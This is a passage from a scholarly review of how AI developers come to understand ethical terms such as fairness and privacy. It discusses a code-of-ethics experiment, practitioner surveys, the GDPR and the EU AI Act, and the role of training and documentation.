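| Building it in | The tool stores no photographs and restricts access to voice recordings | A protection-oriented model of vulnerability, meant for police and border settings, saw little use |

Ethics training might have helped the practitioner who had not thought about profiling, but it would not have helped the academic, who knew what responsible development required and eventually lost motivation.

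Even a successful decision may not last. As the screening tool moved to another institution and spread to other countries, the team adapted its questions and languages. A later developer could add photographs without knowing that anyone had rejected them. Do-Ngoc and Carmel therefore recommend that teams document their reasoning, including the alternatives they rejected, because a review of the finished product would not show what they had deliberately left out.

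The study relies on what developers and other professionals said about their own work. The researchers interviewed no survivors or workers, so it remains an open question whether the workers would have wanted photographs.

### Can a principle shaped by practice still be used to criticise it?

If practice helps to define a principle, practitioners may seem to be beyond criticism. A critic would say that the dark-web investigator, who reduced data protection to data security, understood privacy poorly. But if each profession defines privacy through its own work, the investigator was using the profession's definition. The critic then has no standard by which to object, and every profession could approve its own conduct.

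Do-Ngoc and Carmel do not go that far. They write that concerns were "lost or weakened" at each stage, and a concern can be lost only if someone ought to have acted on it, so they still need a standard that practice can fail to meet. In effect, they have replaced one large gap with four smaller ones. This is useful because each has its own remedy, but it does not show that there was never a gap.

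The history of medicine suggests that practitioners can shape a principle without having final authority over it. Doctors learned what respect for autonomy involves from generations of cases. But doctors in 1847 could have met every standard in their own code while hardly consulting their patients. Practitioners had a great deal to contribute to the new rules that followed Nuremberg and Tuskegee, but the changes came partly from outsiders who had the power to reject the old rules, a court in the first case and Congress in the second.

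Richardson's test also offers some protection, because it lets practitioners add clauses based on their experience only if people who follow the result still satisfy the original norm. This would bar the lender's developer from presenting a change log to applicants as an explanation. The test would not help if the company could also rewrite the norm, as the start-ups Ruster and Davis studied could.

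In that case, much depends on why the company changed it and who had a say. Suppose a start-up drops its promise to explain every decision. If it did so because users found the explanations confusing and asked for a person to talk to, it learned something about transparency from practice. If it did so because the explanations were delaying a launch, it only lowered its standard. The new wording could be identical in both cases, so an outsider could not tell them apart unless the start-up had recorded its reasons.

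## What changes how practitioners understand these terms?

The start-ups that rewrote their promises learned from their own work. Codes of ethics, public scandals, laws and training can also affect how practitioners understand an ethical term, but people may learn the term without learning how to apply it or coming to care about it.

Deng and colleagues separate these effects into awareness, knowledge and attitude. They define awareness as recognising that a concept such as fairness exists and matters to the organisation, whether or not it is part of one's own job. Knowledge is the skill and training needed to deal with it. Attitude is how much people value it compared with other aims, such as releasing a product quickly. A developer at a lender might know that the company has a fairness policy and care enough to delay a launch over it, yet be unable to choose between two fairness metrics.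 A colleague might understand the metrics perfectly but not care enough to delay the launch.

Awareness can also grow without changing a person's working concept. Someone who learns that fairness is a company priority may still believe that any model with more than 80% accuracy is fair. Most of the evidence concerns awareness, which is easier to ask about than working concepts.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

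The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM intends the code to be a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it affects such decisions in software development.

The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. They asked each participant to imagine joining a company as its lead developer. They told about half of the participants that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short cases and, for each, chose between two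 actions or said they were unsure. Most of the cases came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, such as how much user data to collect or how honest to be with a customer.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any of the 11 cases, for students or professionals. Two cases were based on real scandals. One was Volkswagen's use of software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions only when it detected an inspection. The other involved an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo and then joined a competitor.

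| Group | Would write software to evade a test | Would take company data home |
|---|---|---|
| Students shown the code | 5 of 29 (17%) | 0 of 29 |
| Students not shown it | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 34 (3%) |
| Professionals shown the code | 21 of 49 (43%) | 5 of 49 (10%) |
| Professionals not shown it | 21 of 56 (38%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

Two-fifths of the professionals were willing to write the cheating software, so the code of ethics could have improved many of their answers. Inattention doesn't easily explain the students' results either. The researchers tracked how students used the web page with the full code, and excluding the two who had barely looked at it made no difference.

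The experiment is still weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. Both groups were told that the company cared about ethics, so the study compared a specific code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with no mention of ethics. The study was also small. If the code had reduced the share of professionals choosing a certain action from 40% to 30%, the researchers would have had only about a one in five chance of detecting the change. Participants had also only just seen the code, and the company was imaginary, so it could neither promote nor dismiss them. McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, although Vakkuri and colleagues cite the study as showing that the code had no impact on practitioners' work practices.

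Other research on codes is mixed. Pant and colleagues conclude from several older studies that codes substantially influence computing professionals. One of those studies, a survey of 276 professionals, found that having an ethics policy affected how people judged some situations. Pant and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Susan Harrington as evidence that codes influence conduct, but McNamara and colleagues report that Harrington found codes had little effect on computer misuse and that people's tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect.

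### Scandals and public debate

McNamara and colleagues did find one factor associated with different answers, which was mentioning the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 students who mentioned it after the questionnaire had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.013). Only one professional mentioned the scandal.

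The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from seeing how their decisions resemble notorious cases than from reading a code of ethics. This is plausible because the Volkswagen story links an ordinary programming task to early deaths from pollution and some $30 billion in costs, while readers of a code have to make such links themselves. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew the story, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

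AI has had its own scandals and years of public argument since then, and interviewing the same developers again helps show whether they have changed. *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (Vaast, 2025) draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, the later round returned to 26 practitioners from the earlier one. These practitioners thought that people in their field had come to treat AI ethics as more important, whether or not they themselves had much experience of responsible AI work.

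Returning to the same people rules out a more ethically minded group in the second round as the reason for the change, but it doesn't explain why they saw one. Between the two rounds, they had gained three years of experience, their employers had written policies, and ChatGPT had made AI a subject of everyday conversation. A developer can also notice that colleagues talk about ethics more without understanding fairness any differently. Vaast studies moral ambivalence, the difficulty of deciding what to do when there are reasonable arguments on both sides, and greater awareness could make that difficulty worse.

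In *Technical challenges and perception*, Oldfield (2023) repeated the survey that Holstein and colleagues had used to ask practitioners about fairness. A larger share of Oldfield's respondents than of Holstein's said that their teams prioritised fairness, though the two samples were very different. Oldfield thought this could indicate "a general move within the practitioner community", and Deng and colleagues cite the survey among their evidence that awareness has risen.

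| | Holstein and colleagues | Oldfield |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 267 | 21 |
| When they answered | By 2018 | Around 2021 |
| Recruitment | Contacts at more than 40 companies; social media and online forums | Mailing lists, social media, conferences and a newsletter |
| Most common fields | General-purpose technology and "other" | Healthcare and financial services |
| Considered fairness when collecting data | 58% of those with some control over it | A smaller share |

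In Oldfield's survey, 45% said they prioritised fairness, probably nine of the 20 who answered. Even if they had been a random sample, the true figure could easily have been anywhere from about 23% to 68%. Oldfield did no statistical tests and warns that the answers do not apply generally. Some practitioners refused to take the survey because their employers might not like it, but were willing to answer similar questions in a survey with a different title.

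Deng and colleagues date this survey to 2024, the year of the journal issue, but Oldfield submitted the paper in September 2022. The answers therefore cannot show how practitioners reacted to ChatGPT, which came out two months later.

The survey is more useful for showing that people can prioritise fairness without acting on it in every part of their work. More of Oldfield's respondents than Holstein's had some control over data collection, but fewer considered fairness at that stage. Only about 30% had metrics for monitoring fairness, much the same as in Holstein's survey. Oldfield concludes that companies were mainly trying to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, but respondents gave more varied reasons. While 68% wanted to avoid breaking the law and 58% feared a public relations disaster, 60% cited a sense of ethical responsibility and 95% wanted better products.

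Deng and colleagues provide broader evidence that awareness rose. In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work before a researcher asked, and some believed their work raised no such issues. In later studies, even people without a formal role in responsible AI could usually explain why it mattered. Participants in several studies from 2024 and 2025 also said their awareness had grown since they started working on AI, though people in most jobs could say something similar about what they have learned.

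The issues practitioners notice also depend on which debates they hear. Deng and colleagues describe a 2023 comparison in which American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners were more hopeful and saw it as a way to reduce regional income gaps. The review treats the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness. But reducing these gaps is also a fairness concern, so the Chinese practitioners may have understood fairness differently rather than been unaware of it.

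### What practitioners learn from the law

Data protection law has probably shaped what practitioners notice more than any other rule. In the early studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, privacy was the main ethical concern practitioners raised, because of the GDPR and a similar Californian law, though they usually connected it with software in general rather than AI. European practitioners have consistently shown more awareness than others and often mention EU rules when explaining how they learned about privacy and security. In the United States and Britain, people more often first became aware through company policies and public debate.

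Voluntary principles can have a similar effect if a government promotes them. Australian practitioners traced their awareness of fairness, accountability and even contestability to their government's AI principles.

Law can also give a principle more weight inside a company. Practitioners use the risk of breaking a law, including one that has not yet taken effect, to persuade managers to pay for responsible AI work. This works best in companies that already have legal and compliance departments. But staff may still not know how to meet a formal requirement. Several studies of finance, healthcare and human resources found that organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff systematic support or assigned people with the right expertise.

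Strict rules can also make ethics routine, as with the healthcare developer whose team thought about it "even less" because of regulation. That may be good for patients, since a team that follows a sound rule out of habit is more dependable than one that debates it every time. But the team may overlook problems the rules don't cover, which might include a model working worse for some patients than for others.

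The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, covers far more of the vocabulary of AI ethics than data protection law does. Early studies suggest that practitioners have been quicker to see that the Act matters than to learn what it requires. In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey of 15 people, respondents rated the Act as highly important, but their most common description of their own understanding was "basic knowledge", chosen by five. Six relied on checklists, tables or wiki pages to review compliance, and seven reported spending less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the Act and the GDPR.

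*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined what developers write rather than what they tell researchers. The study searched more than five million records on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and found just over 1,500 that mentioned the AI Act, about three in every 10,000. The small number is hard to interpret because many hobby projects have no reason to mention the Act and a developer can comply without saying so. Developers who did mention it often claimed to comply, made the people who used their models responsible for complying, or argued that the Act did not apply to them. They wrote more about who was responsible than about how anyone would comply. Before the Act existed, some engineers already expected the next engineer or the client to deal with harm, so the law may have given some developers a new way to express an old idea of accountability.

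Developers at the same company can learn different things from the same law, depending on the task. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) followed three tasks for eight weeks after a workshop on complying with the Act. The developers already considered the first task, keeping logs, a priority. The second was telling users that they were dealing with AI, where complying meant documenting something the team already did. The third, writing technical documentation, was an added burden. The researchers picked these tasks to illustrate different relationships between law and development, so the tasks do not show how common each relationship is.

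Rules can confuse practitioners as well as teach them. Interviewees in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) questioned whether companies were ready to comply, and many companies dealt with risks only after problems had arisen. The paper notes that the GDPR has widely adopted compliance frameworks, while AI rules do not yet. It is also unclear when a change to a high-risk system becomes a "substantial modification", which can move legal duties from one company to another. Oldfield had already blamed growing regulation for "indecision and overwhelm" among practitioners. The evidence was thin because only two people answered the question about what might limit their company's use of AI, though both named regulation.

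### Training and documents

In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, a dissertation about engineers who prepare training data, Boyd (2020) uses "ethical sensitivity" to mean a person's tendency to notice, analyse and act on the parts of their work that affect society. Noticing, analysing and acting are separate abilities, and a document or course may improve only one of them.

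A datasheet is a standard description of where a dataset came from and what it contains. If the datasheet for the exam-monitoring software's photographs shows that few include people with dark skin, an engineer is more likely to notice the shortage. The engineer still has to work out that the software will fail to recognise some students more often than others, and someone then has to pay for more photographs.

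Sometimes a good question is enough to make practitioners notice an ethical problem. Holstein and colleagues asked product managers whether their teams had ever run into fairness problems. When managers could not think of any, the interviewers asked about other unexpected issues, and some managers then realised that they had relevant experiences. Google's guidebook for teams designing AI products may have a similar effect. Practitioners in a 2023 study said it had made them aware of risks to customers that they had overlooked.

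Learning to apply a concept usually takes longer. Practitioners pick up much of what they know on the job, from mentors, colleagues and informal groups, and many of the papers that Deng and colleagues reviewed recommend that companies support this with formal training. Others recommend that universities teach AI ethics as part of computer science. People also need to learn to explain their work to one another. Data scientists often have no training in presenting the results of a fairness audit to managers or designers, while many product managers and compliance staff feel unprepared to turn a policy into something engineers can build.

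Practitioners increasingly know the terms, but many still do not know how to apply them. More than 120 of the 161 papers, from throughout the period, report that practitioners lack expertise or training, even when responsible AI is their job. More than 120 also report that companies give this work low priority, so at least 80 papers must report both problems.

Interview studies from 2021, 2022 and 2025 all found practitioners who wanted to use fairness toolkits but often did not understand the difference between measures such as disparate impact, which compares groups' approval rates, and equal opportunity. The lender was fair by one of these measures and unfair by the other. Recent studies find that generative AI has worsened this lack of knowledge.
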